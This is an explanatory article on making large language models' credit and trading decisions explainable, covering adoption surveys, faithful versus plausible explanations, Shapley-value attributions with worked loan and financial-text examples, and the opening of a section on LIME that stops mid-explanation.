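# Explaining the decisions of large language models in credit and trading

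## Language models in credit and trading decisions, and what makes them opaque

Lenders and investment firms use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and which securities to buy or sell. Some of these models are now large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. LLMs, such as those behind ChatGPT, can score a borrower, identify bad news in an annual report, propose a trade, or draft the letter that tells an applicant why the lender refused the loan.

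An LLM is a black box in that its users can see its inputs and outputs, but nobody can read its reasons off its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. This is a problem in finance because many refused borrowers have a legal right to reasons and because firms answer to supervisors for the models they run. Researchers in explainable AI have built a range of methods that supply reasons for a model's output, but it is hard to establish that these reasons are the ones that produced the decision.

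### One loan application, from form to probability

An invented applicant earns 52,000 dollars a year, spends 38% of it on existing debts, missed one payment in the past two years and wants 15,000 dollars to pay off credit cards. Each of these inputs is a feature, which the bank's database stores as a column in a table. An LLM takes text, so a short program first inserts the values into a template to produce sentences such as "The applicant earns 52,000 dollars a year." The text ends with a question, such as "Will this applicant default, yes or no?"

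A second program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. A person can still follow everything up to this point, because the "38" has its own place in the sequence and its own vector.

The vectors then pass through dozens of layers. In each layer an operation called attention adds to every token's vector a weighted mixture of the vectors before it, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. After one layer the vector at "38" already carries something about the income stated earlier. After all of them, the vector at the very end of the text carries a blend of the whole application, and the model computes its answer from that last vector. It assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. The lender's program needs only the scores for "yes" and "no", here $z_{yes}$ and $z_{no}$,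 and turns them into a probability:

$$p(\text{default}) = \frac{e^{z_{yes}}}{e^{z_{yes}} + e^{z_{no}}}$$

With scores of 1.2 for "yes" and 2.6 for "no", the result is about 0.20. If the lender's cut-off is 15%, the lender refuses the applicant. Before treating 0.20 as a default rate, the lender still has to check how often borrowers with that score default. Some lenders might instead ask the model to write out a number, or train a small extra layer on past loans to output the probability directly, but the input still passes through the model's layers in the same way.

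A scorecard, the traditional tool of consumer lending, might deduct 25 points for debts at 38% of income and 40 for the missed payment, and the largest deductions are the reasons for a refusal. The LLM's arithmetic contains no deduction for debt. The readable reason is lost inside the layers, somewhere after "38" stops having its own vector and before the two scores come out. An engineer with access to the parameters could print every multiplication, but there are billions of them and none is labelled.

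When someone asks the model to explain its verdict, the model predicts more text, with the verdict now part of its input. Nothing in this procedure ensures that the explanation matches the arithmetic that produced 0.20.

### Four roles, and how common each is

LLMs have four roles in finance. They score borrowers, process text and pass the result to another model, act as trading or advisory agents, and write explanations of decisions made elsewhere. Published surveys mostly count AI systems by business area, so the evidence on each role is indirect.

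Almost all large institutions use AI in some form. The broadest recent evidence for Britain is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 responding firms use AI, and generative AI, the category that includes LLMs, makes up 56% of the systems they reported. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models, a closely related category, made up 17% of use cases. The respondents and definitions changed between the two surveys, but those changes are unlikely to account for such a large increase. In Japan, more than 90% of institutions use generative AI, according to a Bank of Japan survey covered in Central Banking's *Over 90% of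 Japan’s financial institutions use GenAI* (2026), though most of them said it needs improvement.

Most of this activity has little to do with loan decisions. Operations and IT account for about 31% of the British systems, the largest share of any area, and firms rated only around 7% of their systems as highly material to the business.

The **LLM as scorer** is the role in the worked example, and the one with the least evidence of use. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviews 60 papers, some of which apply GPT models to credit scoring where data are scarce. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF, 2026) surveyed 352 financial firms worldwide and found that 54% were at least piloting AI for credit risk and underwriting. That figure covers every kind of AI, not just LLMs, and the centre lists credit underwriting among the common uses of older machine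 learning. This includes gradient-boosted trees, a standard method for tabular data that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

European figures are lower still for systems in production. The European Central Bank (2025) held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. Those ten were about 67% of the large banks that reported such a system in production, which implies a total of roughly fifteen. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number is growing, based on the ECB's annual data collection. These AI systems are not necessarily LLMs. The European Banking Authority's *Special topic* on artificial intelligence, which draws on its spring 2024 questionnaire, lists regression analysis and decision trees among the methods that most EU banks use. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) notes that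 scorecards also remain common in regulated lending because they are easy to audit. Much of lending therefore still relies on scorecards and boosted trees, and LLMs rarely decide on their own who gets a loan.

**The LLM as reader.** Here the LLM turns text into a feature, and another model makes the prediction. Golec and AlabdulJalil describe systems in which a language model derives a risk indicator from text and passes it to a tree-based model such as XGBoost. In investment, Evite and colleagues describe LLMs that extract sentiment and events from news and company disclosures for use in risk and portfolio models. Even if the second model is readable, and a reviewer can see that "negative tone in the borrower's statement" lowered the score, the reviewer still can't see why the LLM called the tone negative. The closest adoption figures come from CCAF, which found that 69% of fintechs and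 49% of traditional institutions were at least piloting AI for investment research and idea generation, again counting all kinds of AI.

**The LLM as agent.** An agent works towards a given goal in several steps, using databases and other software. Of the 105 British firms that completed the full survey, 80% have deployed agents of some kind and 80% use them for decision support, DIGIT reports. Only 2% have agents with broad autonomy, and no more than 9% use agents, or expect to in the coming year, for executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. The large trading houses appear to be as cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

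**The LLM as writer of explanations.** In this role, another model makes the decision and the LLM puts the reasons into words. Evite and colleagues report that institutions are experimenting with LLMs that turn numerical explanations, rule outputs or policy logic into prose for relationship managers, call-centre staff and compliance officers. None of the surveys cited here measures how many institutions do this. In CCAF's sample, 272 firms use generative AI and only 79 use explainable AI of any type, which suggests the practice is still new.

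*Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a poll of 300 banking leaders by FT Longitude, sponsored by SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI products to banks. In it, 82% said that their organisations use generative AI for decision-making. This need not contradict the British regulators' much lower figure of 9%, since "decision-making" could cover anything from summarising a credit file to approving the loan. In the same poll, 63% said they would accept a black box if it performed better than an explainable model, and 92% said that at least one LLM in their institution had been developed or was running outside formal governance.

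Regulators expect adoption to spread further into credit and trading. In a 2026 reply to a parliamentary inquiry, the Bank of England listed credit risk assessment and trading among the "edge cases" that adoption is now reaching. A year earlier, an official said most British projects aimed to make existing processes more efficient, and that credit pricing and algorithmic trading had changed little so far, according to a conference summary by the think tank Eurofi (2025).

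### Where the opacity comes from

The term "black box" covers several problems with different remedies. Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three of them in a 2016 article on machine learning.

Secrecy is the simplest source of opacity. A lender may keep its scorecard confidential to protect a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming it. The reasons for its credit decisions exist in readable form, and the lender could disclose them.

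Lack of expertise is a different obstacle, which training and better documentation help reduce. A published formula or a page of code doesn't help someone who cannot read it, including many people inside financial firms. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of the firms using AI in the 2024 British survey had only a "partial understanding" of it.

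Scale is the obstacle in the worked example. When a prediction depends on billions of parameters acting together, even a qualified expert with full access to the model cannot find a reason for the prediction, because the computation does not divide into steps that match human concepts. Gradient-boosted trees have a milder form of this problem, since a person can read any one tree but cannot follow the sum of a thousand. Explanation methods exist mainly because of scale, since a lender could address secrecy by publishing the model and lack of expertise by teaching people how it works.

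LLMs add complications because most financial firms rent them. Training one from scratch costs so much that only a few specialised companies do it, and CCAF notes that many institutions deploy models they did not build. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that third-party systems make up 53% of the AI systems that UK firms rate as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the third-party systems they use, compared with 77% for systems built in-house, and 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts instead.

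A firm that rents a model usually cannot see its weights (parameters), so it cannot use methods that examine activity inside the network. It can only send in inputs and study the outputs. The firm usually cannot see the training data either, so it cannot check whether that data included the companies, events or loan records it is using to test the model.

A vendor can also update the model without changing the product name, so an explanation that was accurate for credit refusals in March may not describe the model running in June. Unless the contract fixes the version, the lender may be unable to rerun an old decision.

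An LLM's decision can also depend on how the template is worded, although neither applicants nor banks would call the wording a reason. A scorecard gives the same result whether the form says "late payment" or "delinquency", but an LLM receives different tokens and can return a different probability. For an applicant near the cut-off, that may be enough to change the outcome.

A firm that downloads an open-weight model and runs it in-house has the weights and can freeze the version. But the model is still large and sensitive to wording.

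### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Evite and colleagues take this distinction from the computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, and worry that LLMs may write explanations that are plausible but not faithful to the underlying model.

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it refused the loan because their debts were too high relative to their income. Any loan officer would find this plausible, but it is false if the model's output depended on the stated purpose of the loan and would have been the same with debts at 20% of income. The applicant may spend a year paying down debt and then be refused again.

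An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. Evite and colleagues cite work on online lenders in which traces such as a borrower's email provider or operating system predicted default at least as well as credit bureau scores. "You were refused partly because of your email provider" could be an entirely faithful explanation of such a model, but few people would find it convincing. A bank that chooses its explanation method by asking readers which version they prefer will tend to drop explanations like this, the ones that reveal something wrong with the model.

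There are two broad ways to explain a model's predictions. One is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has made its prediction. This works with almost any model, including a rented one, but because the explanation is separate from the model, it can be wrong about it, and someone has to test it. The other is to use a model that is readable by design, such as a scorecard or a short decision tree. Its calculation is the explanation, so there is little question of whether the explanation is faithful. The usual objection is that readable models predict less well on complicated data, though Evite and colleagues point to evidence from finance that the difference is sometimes small.

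### Who needs an explanation

An applicant who is refused credit needs a few specific reasons that are true of their case, preferably including something they can correct or change. In many places the law requires lenders to give reasons. The applicant has the most to lose from an unfaithful explanation and is the least able to detect one, because they see only one decision and cannot rerun the model.

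The loan officer has to defend the decision to a customer or a committee, and sometimes has to override it. Evite and colleagues interviewed twenty finance professionals and describe users who are comfortable with numbers but are not AI specialists. These users need something they can put in a file note or use to answer a regulator. The interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions, while ease of understanding affected whether people adopted a tool at all, which gives a bank a commercial reason to favour plausible explanations.

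A model validator works for the same bank as the team that built the model, but independently of that team, and tests the model before and during use. The validator needs to know how the model behaves over thousands of cases, whether its explanations stay the same when nothing relevant has changed, and whether they hold up when someone alters the inputs, so one well-written paragraph about one applicant is of little value. Vendor-supplied models make this work harder. Wraight reports that 54% of respondents to the 2026 British survey named applying model risk principles to such models as a governance difficulty.

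Finally, the supervisor rarely looks at individual loans. It needs evidence that the firm understands and controls its models, in records complete enough for an outsider to reconstruct a decision. Unlike any single bank, it is also concerned with what happens when many firms depend on the same few providers.

### Three measures

Validators and researchers use the following measures to judge predictions, explanations and trading results.

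- **ROC-AUC** is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- **Kendall's tau** measures the agreement between two rankings, for instance two methods' orderings of the features behind a refusal, as the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order, and runs from -1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).
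- **The Sharpe ratio** is a portfolio's average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of that excess return.

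## Dividing a prediction among its inputs with Shapley values

Unlike a scorecard, an LLM or a large set of boosted trees contains no point deductions that a lender could give as reasons for a refusal. An attribution is an attempt to reconstruct such deductions from outside the model. It gives each feature a signed number for its contribution to the prediction. The best-known attributions follow a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s for sharing a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Here the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and that of a chosen baseline. SHAP is the family of methods that apply Shapley's rule to machine-learning models.

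### The formula and its axioms

Let $N$ be the set of $n$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's prediction when the features in the subset $S$ have the applicant's values and all the others have baseline values. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ joins the features already in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the prediction when feature $i$ switches from the baseline's value to the applicant's, taken over every order in which the features can be switched one at a time.

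Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms. Chen and Guo (2026) restate them for language models in *Shapley in Context*. For a loan, the axioms mean the following.

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the applicant's predicted risk minus the baseline's, with nothing left over.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that change the prediction by the same amount in every combination with the others get equal attributions.
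- **Dummy.** A feature that never changes the prediction gets zero. If the model's output is the same for every postcode, whatever else is on the form, then postcode cannot turn up among the reasons.
- **Linearity.** If a lender adds the outputs of two models, the attributions add too. This is convenient for gradient-boosted trees, whose output is a sum over many trees.

These are rules for dividing a gap fairly. They don't cover what would happen if the applicant changed something, although most people would read the result that way.

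### A worked example: debt and default

Suppose a model uses two features, high debts and a past default, and predicts these default risks:

| | No past default | Past default |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline debts | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| High debts | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The applicant has both problems, so their predicted risk is 0.60 against a baseline of 0.10. There are two possible orderings. If debts switch first, they raise the risk from 0.10 to 0.20. If they switch second, after the past default, they raise it from 0.30 to 0.60. The attributions average the two:

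$$\phi_{debt} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.20-0.10)+(0.60-0.30)\big] = 0.20$$

$$\phi_{default} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.30-0.10)+(0.60-0.20)\big] = 0.30$$

They sum to 0.50, which is the whole gap, as completeness requires.

Suppose the applicant learns that debts account for 0.20 of their risk, and pays them off. Their risk falls from 0.60 to 0.30, the value in the top right cell of the table, which is for applicants with baseline debts and a past default. The attribution suggests a fall of only 0.20, to 0.40. If the lender's cut-off were 0.35, the model would approve the loan, but an applicant relying on the attribution would expect a second refusal.

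The difference comes from the interaction between the two features. High debts add 0.10 to the risk of someone with a clean record and 0.30 to the risk of someone who has defaulted before. This applicant has defaulted before, so only the 0.30 applies to them, but the Shapley value averages it with the 0.10. In a model with no interactions, such as a simple scorecard, a feature's attribution equals the effect of returning it to its baseline value, so people who learned to read scorecards are likely to misread SHAP.

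Lenders often do the calculation in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, because they usually fit their models on that scale. In this example, debts contribute about 1.03 and the default about 1.57, nearly the same shares as before.

### Removing a feature

A model needs a value for every feature, so removing a feature means replacing its value. The worked example uses the value from a single reference applicant, a method called baseline Shapley. Other methods average over many borrowers. Interventional SHAP keeps the features in $S$ at the applicant's values and draws the rest from the general pool of borrowers. Conditional SHAP draws the rest only from borrowers who resemble the applicant on the features in $S$.

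With an LLM, one can also delete the sentence about debts from the prompt. But the model then scores an application that doesn't mention debts, and its output may rise simply because the information is missing. This differs from comparing high debts with ordinary ones.

The choice of baseline can change the attribution even when the applicant and the model stay the same. In the worked example, suppose the baseline borrower also has high debts but has never defaulted. The gap is then 0.60 minus 0.20, or 0.40, and Shapley values attribute all of it to the past default and none to debts.

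*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), from the model risk group at Wells Fargo, lists some candidates for the baseline. Lenders commonly use very good values of every feature, though the authors think the median or another percentile is more reasonable. The most favourable choice for the applicant is the nearest point at which the model would approve the loan, since it shows the smallest change that would have been enough for approval. But that point differs between applicants, which makes it hard to explain to customers, and it depends on a decision boundary that is itself an estimate. A lender can also limit the search for the nearest point to features the applicant can change. The authors leave the choice open because their formula works with any of these baselines.

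The choice of comparison group can decide which reason comes first. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated a credit bureau, trained boosted trees on its records and compared each refused applicant with 50 who had narrowly passed. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue debt) and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When the comparison group was a random sample of narrow passes, the delinquency made the largest contribution. Sudjianto and Burakov then chose the narrow passes that the trees sorted most similarly to the applicant. These people had delinquency histories closer to the applicant's but used only 27% of their revolving credit on average, and revolving credit use became the largest contributor.

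Both results are correct Shapley values for the same model and the same person. The delinquency explains more of the gap from the first comparison group, which mostly lacks it, than from the second, which partly shares it. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the Shapley rule gives no basis for preferring either group. The principal reason a lender has to name could therefore depend on the choice of comparison group, a technical setting that the applicant never sees.

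### Features that overlap

Credit files contain the same information in several forms. For example, they may list late payments over both six and twelve months, or a card's balance, its limit and the ratio of the two. This overlap causes problems for every method of removing a feature.

Overwriting features one at a time can create records that no real person could have. If a program replaces the card balance but leaves the limit and the ratio alone, the three numbers are inconsistent, and the model must score a record unlike anything in its training data. The attribution then depends partly on how the model behaves on untested kinds of input. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore replace balance, limit and ratio as one block.

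Conditional SHAP avoids most of these impossible records, but it can credit a feature the model does not use. Suppose a file contains the same debt figure in two columns and the model uses only one of them. Either column reveals the other, so conditional SHAP treats them as interchangeable and splits the credit equally. Interventional SHAP gives all the credit to the column the model uses. This better explains what produced the output in this case, even though the method may have used impossible records.

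Splitting credit among overlapping features can also move a reason down the list. Nair and colleagues trained a neural network on 50,000 simulated card customers and explained the refusal of an applicant with a predicted default risk of 0.858, using a reference applicant with a risk of 0.016. They computed the attributions for ten separate features, then again after merging overlapping features into five groups.

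| | Separate features | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 31.3%, 16.6% and 28.9% (three features) | 75.7% |
| Age of credit history | 26.5% | 30.2% |
| Balances | 0.5% and −3.4% (two features) | −5.5% |
| Share of credit in use | 0.0% and −0.4% (two features) | −0.3% |
| Recent credit inquiries | 0.0% and 0.0% (two features) | 0.0% |

When the measures of late payment are kept separate, the age of the credit history looks almost as important as any one of them. When they are merged, late payment looks more than twice as important as the age of the credit history. The merged attribution also differs slightly from the sum of the separate ones, and the attribution for the age of the credit history changes even though that input was not merged with anything.

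Shapley values can also give one of two overlapping features most of their combined attribution. For another refused applicant in the same study, credit inquiries over the past 12 months received 31.2% and inquiries over 24 months only 5.7%, although the applicant was further from the reference on the 24-month count. Nair and colleagues suspect that this may be an artefact of the correlation between the two. Merging such features solves the problem but loses detail. Sudjianto and Burakov note that a lender cannot tell from a large attribution for the revolving-credit block whether the problem was a high balance, a low limit or heavy use.

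When two features overlap, chance in training can even affect which one gets the credit. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that uses both income and the debt-to-income ratio. Retraining the model with a different random seed may switch the top SHAP feature from one to the other. The paper, by independent researchers, reports unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. It also proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once reflect a single model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of features in order.

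Each set of attributions can be accurate for its own model, so this instability is not an error in SHAP. But a reason that is true of the model in use may still be an accident of how that model was trained. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where two features cannot be separated. That may suit a validator who wants to know what matters in the data, but it is less suitable for explaining a credit refusal, which came from one particular model.

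### What an attribution cannot reveal

In the debt example, the attribution gave the right direction for the effect of a change but the wrong size. In general, the direction is not reliable either.

A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature is the share of income that goes on debts, which is 38% for this applicant. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the predicted risk at 38% minus the baseline risk, say 0.20. The model's risk curve might be rising at 38%, so that paying off a little debt would lower the predicted risk. Or the curve might be falling there, towards a dip just above 38%, so that paying off a little would raise it. The attribution is 0.20 in both cases, because it compares 38% with a distant baseline and contains no information about the risk at 37%.

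Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this into a general result. It covers every attribution method that is complete and also linear, in the sense that when a model is a sum of separate one-feature functions, each feature gets what it would get alone. SHAP qualifies. Suppose a user wants to tell two kinds of behaviour near the applicant apart, such as "risk rises with debts" and "risk falls with debts", and has only the attribution to go on. Then for any decision rule the user adopts,

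$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance of correctly recognising one behaviour and specificity the chance of correctly recognising the other, each for the least favourable model that fits the description. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the theorem's limit. SHAP has both completeness and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues misread the theorem when they summarise it as saying that the two properties cannot coexist.

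The theorem requires that the feature can vary around the applicant's value, that some of the baseline lies outside the range of interest, and that the class of possible models is flexible enough to vary freely outside that range. Ordinary neural networks meet this last condition. Linear models do not, and their attributions do give the right direction.

The theorem covers the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments to see whether real models cause this much trouble. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one of credit approvals, and used attributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. They checked the guesses by changing the feature and rerunning the model. They also tested whether attributions could show if the output responded to a feature at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all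 of the experiments.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone would have allowed. By this standard, interventional SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can isolate individual borrowers in tiny regions, so someone could change its predictions for any finite list of other people without changing the applicant's SHAP values. SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth. In one of the paper's examples, however, two perfectly correlated features make SHAP uninformative even for a simple class of models, because the attributions depend on feature combinations that never occur in the data.

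"Informative" is a low standard, since ruling out a single pattern is enough to meet it. Still, the result suggests that a lender can benefit from restricting the model. Nair and colleagues recommend requiring predicted risk to rise with features such as missed payments. The lender then knows the direction of the effect before computing any attribution, and needs SHAP only to divide the gap among the inputs. There is no such guarantee for an LLM scorer, because nobody has shown that its output rises steadily with debts or changes slowly from one value to the next.

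Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. In the debt example, one extra prediction with the debts cleared and the past default left in place gives the 0.30 that the attribution did not show. Broader questions require more predictions. The researchers estimate that a user would need about 20,000 to achieve a detection rate above 90% when testing whether a fairly smooth model responds to small changes anywhere among ten features.

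### The cost of explaining an LLM scorer

SHAP needs only a model's outputs, so a firm can use it on a rented LLM. However, the number of outputs needed grows quickly with the number of features. Two features have four subsets, but 21 features have about 2.1 million, and each prediction is a separate call to the LLM.

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, used a cheaper estimator to explain how four open-weight LLMs scored cases in three financial datasets, one of them a set of 79,206 loan applications. It samples a few orderings of the features instead of working through every subset:

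1. A clustering algorithm condenses the dataset into five typical cases, which serve as the background.
2. The program shuffles the 21 features into a random order.
3. It fills the prompt with the values of one background case and records the probability that the LLM returns.
4. It replaces those values with the applicant's, one at a time in the shuffled order. After each replacement it calls the LLM again and credits the change in probability to the feature it has just replaced.
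5. It repeats this for the other background cases and for three more orderings, and averages the results.

One pass takes 22 evaluations, one at the start and one after each of the 21 replacements. With four orderings and five background cases the total is

$$4 \times 22 \times 5 = 440$$

calls per applicant. AlMarri and colleagues explained 250 cases from each dataset, which at this rate comes to 110,000 calls for one LLM on the loan data. They put the cost of KernelExplainer, an older estimator that fits a weighted regression to sampled subsets, at about 2,205 calls per applicant, five times as many. The figure of 440 may be too low, however. The rule they give for setting the number of orderings assumes about two evaluations per feature in each ordering, which would nearly double the total to around 840.

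Either way, four orderings are a tiny sample of the roughly $5 \times 10^{19}$ that 21 features allow. In the debt example, a single ordering would give debts an attribution of either 0.10 or 0.30, depending on the shuffle. The steps within any one ordering always add up to the full gap, so attributions can have the correct total and still be poor estimates. An LLM adds more noise if it rounds its probabilities or gives different answers to the same prompt. The accuracy of these SHAP values matters because AlMarri and colleagues use them as the standard for judging the LLMs' own explanations.

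### Attributions for financial text

A news item has no columns, so someone first has to decide what counts as a feature. Chen and Guo divide a sentence into phrases and use a neutral phrase, or nothing at all, as the baseline for each. Take "The company reported strong earnings", with "strong" and "earnings" as the two features. The baseline for "strong" is an empty space and the baseline for "earnings" is "financial statement". If $f$ is the model's sentiment score for the sentence that ends in the given words, the attribution for "strong" is

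$$\phi_{strong} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(\text{strong financial statement}) - f(\text{financial statement})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(\text{strong earnings}) - f(\text{earnings})\big]$$

This is the same calculation as for debt and default, with four sentences in place of four borrowers.

Chen and Guo applied Shapley values to FinBERT, a language model tuned on financial text. FinBERT returns the probabilities that a text is positive, neutral or negative, and the score is the probability of positive minus the probability of negative. With a third phrase, "for this quarter", added, the sentence scored 0.94 and the baseline sentence scored −0.04. The attributions were 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter", which add up to the 0.98 gap between the two scores.

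When Chen and Guo replaced "strong" with "stable", the score fell only slightly, to 0.87. "Stable" received an attribution of 0.57, while the attribution for "earnings" rose from 0.05 to 0.34. "Strong" is good news almost regardless of what follows it, but "stable" depends on "earnings" for its positive meaning. An attribution therefore applies to a word only in a particular sentence, so an analyst can't collect attributions into a dictionary of good and bad words.

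A second example uses BART-Large-MNLI, a general-purpose language model, to sort companies into sectors. The model gave the description "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace" a 0.56 probability of belonging to the technology sector. The probability was 0.82 without "lending", 0.05 without "AI", and 0.24 without either. The Shapley values are 0.55 for "AI" and about −0.22 for "lending". For the finance sector, the signs reverse, with −0.31 for "AI" and 0.48 for "lending".

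Phrases are too small a unit for a long document. US listed companies describe their main risks in a section of their annual reports that often runs to more than ten pages under a few headings. Chen and Guo treated all the text under each heading as a single feature and had GPT-5.2 score the risk from 0 to 10. Six headings give 64 combinations to score, and seven give 128. They repeated the procedure 30 times and averaged the results.

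Silicon Valley Bank's report for 2022, the year before it collapsed, scored 10.0. Credit risks contributed 4.04, market and liquidity risks 2.75, three other headings about 1 each, and general risk factors 0.22. Wells Fargo's 2024 report also scored 10.0, with regulatory risks contributing 2.11, almost as much as credit risks. For the shoe company Crocs, the baseline was the previous year's report, so the score measured the change in risk on a scale from −10 to 10. The score was 5.33, mostly from the headings that covered the purchase of another shoe brand and the debt Crocs took on to pay for it, while risks from the economy fell by 0.70 as the pandemic eased.

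### Whether agreement with intuition shows faithfulness

Chen and Guo argue that these results make financial sense, and that this is a reason to trust the method. Wells Fargo had spent years under regulatory restrictions after its fake-accounts scandal, and Silicon Valley Bank's filing warned about interest rates and liquidity. Chen and Guo prove that baseline Shapley values obey several further axioms drawn from financial knowledge. One is that a word's attribution cannot be negative if the word raises the model's score in every context, compared with its baseline.

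However, the condition in that axiom concerns the model's behaviour, not finance. If FinBERT had learned to treat "strong" as bad news, a faithful attribution for "strong" would be negative, and analysts would think it wrong. A sensible-looking attribution can therefore mean that the model is sensible and the attribution faithful, or that the attribution fails to show something odd in the model.

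Attributions are more revealing when the result looks wrong. BART-Large-MNLI gave a description of the hedge fund Voleon a 64% probability of belonging to technology and only 14% for finance. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" added 0.50 to the technology score, while "trading strategies" added just 0.06 to the finance score. No financial expert would reason this way, so the attribution is useful because it exposes a weakness in the model. It is also probably faithful, at least as a description of how the output varies across the combinations of phrases tested.

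The evidence for the bank results is much weaker because of how Chen and Guo obtained the scores. Their prompt contains the entire risk section, lists all the combinations of headings, and asks GPT-5.2 to score them all in a single reply. They never remove any text, so the scores are GPT-5.2's statements about how it would score a shorter document. The Shapley formula divides up these stated scores, which makes the resulting attribution closer to a self-explanation than to a measurement of the model's behaviour.

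The prompt also supplies some of the answers, since it instructs GPT-5.2 to score boilerplate 0 and to give high scores to risks that are specific to the firm and bear on its balance sheet. Chen and Guo present the low figure for Silicon Valley Bank's general risk factors as something the model recognised, but the instructions also called for a low figure. GPT-5.2's training data probably included the bank's failure as well. Even so, the results match events only loosely. The bank failed because of losses on bonds and a run on deposits, which belong under market and liquidity risks, and these came second to credit risks.

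Chen and Guo's appendix contains evidence that the shortcut can fail. When they tried it on the Crocs comparison, GPT-5.2 first picked one year as riskier and then gave every combination a score with the same sign. They switched to a separate call for each combination, which took more than two minutes of computing time on average, compared with about ten seconds for the banks. These separate calls produced the negative figure for economic risks. The Crocs attributions are therefore more likely to be faithful than those for the two banks.

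Chen and Guo tested fidelity by checking that the score changes more when they drop the headings with the largest attributions than those with the smallest. For the banks, however, the scores with headings dropped appear to come from the same kind of reply as the attributions, so the two would tend to agree in any case. A stronger test would delete a section, such as credit, from the filing, send the rest to GPT-5.2 in a fresh call, and compare the new score with the one originally reported for that combination of headings. Testing all 64 combinations for Silicon Valley Bank 30 times each would take 1,920 calls, about as many as explaining four or five loan applicants by AlMarri and colleagues' method. Wells Fargo's filing has seven headings and would take twice as many. Repeating the test without the bank's name and other identifying details would help show how much of the score came from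 the text rather than from what GPT-5.2 had learned about the bank in training.

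## Local linear approximations, and why attribution methods disagree

SHAP compares an applicant with a baseline that may be very different from the applicant. LIME, the other widely used attribution method, describes how the model behaves for inputs close to the applicant's. Analysts who run both methods on the same model often get different reasons for the same prediction, as can two analysts who use the same method.

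### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea is that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still be roughly linear around a single case. For the invented applicant who spends 38% of their income on debts, the procedure is as follows:

1. A program makes several thousand altered copies of the application by drawing new values for income, debts, missed payments and loan size at random. With a text, it deletes random words instead.
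2. It sends every copy to the lender's model and records the predicted risk.
3. It gives each copy a weight, close to 1 if the copy resembles the original and close to 0 if it is very different.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted results, using only a few features. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

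Here $f$ is the lender's model, $x$ is the original application, $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is that copy in the form $g$ uses, such as a list of which words are present. $D$ measures the distance between the copy and the original, and $\Omega$ rules out any $g$ with more than a set number of features. Since an exact search would take too long, Ribeiro and colleagues first pick the features with Lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, and then fit their coefficients by least squares.

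The width $\sigma$ determines how far the neighbourhood extends. Suppose the model gives these risks when only the applicant's debts change:

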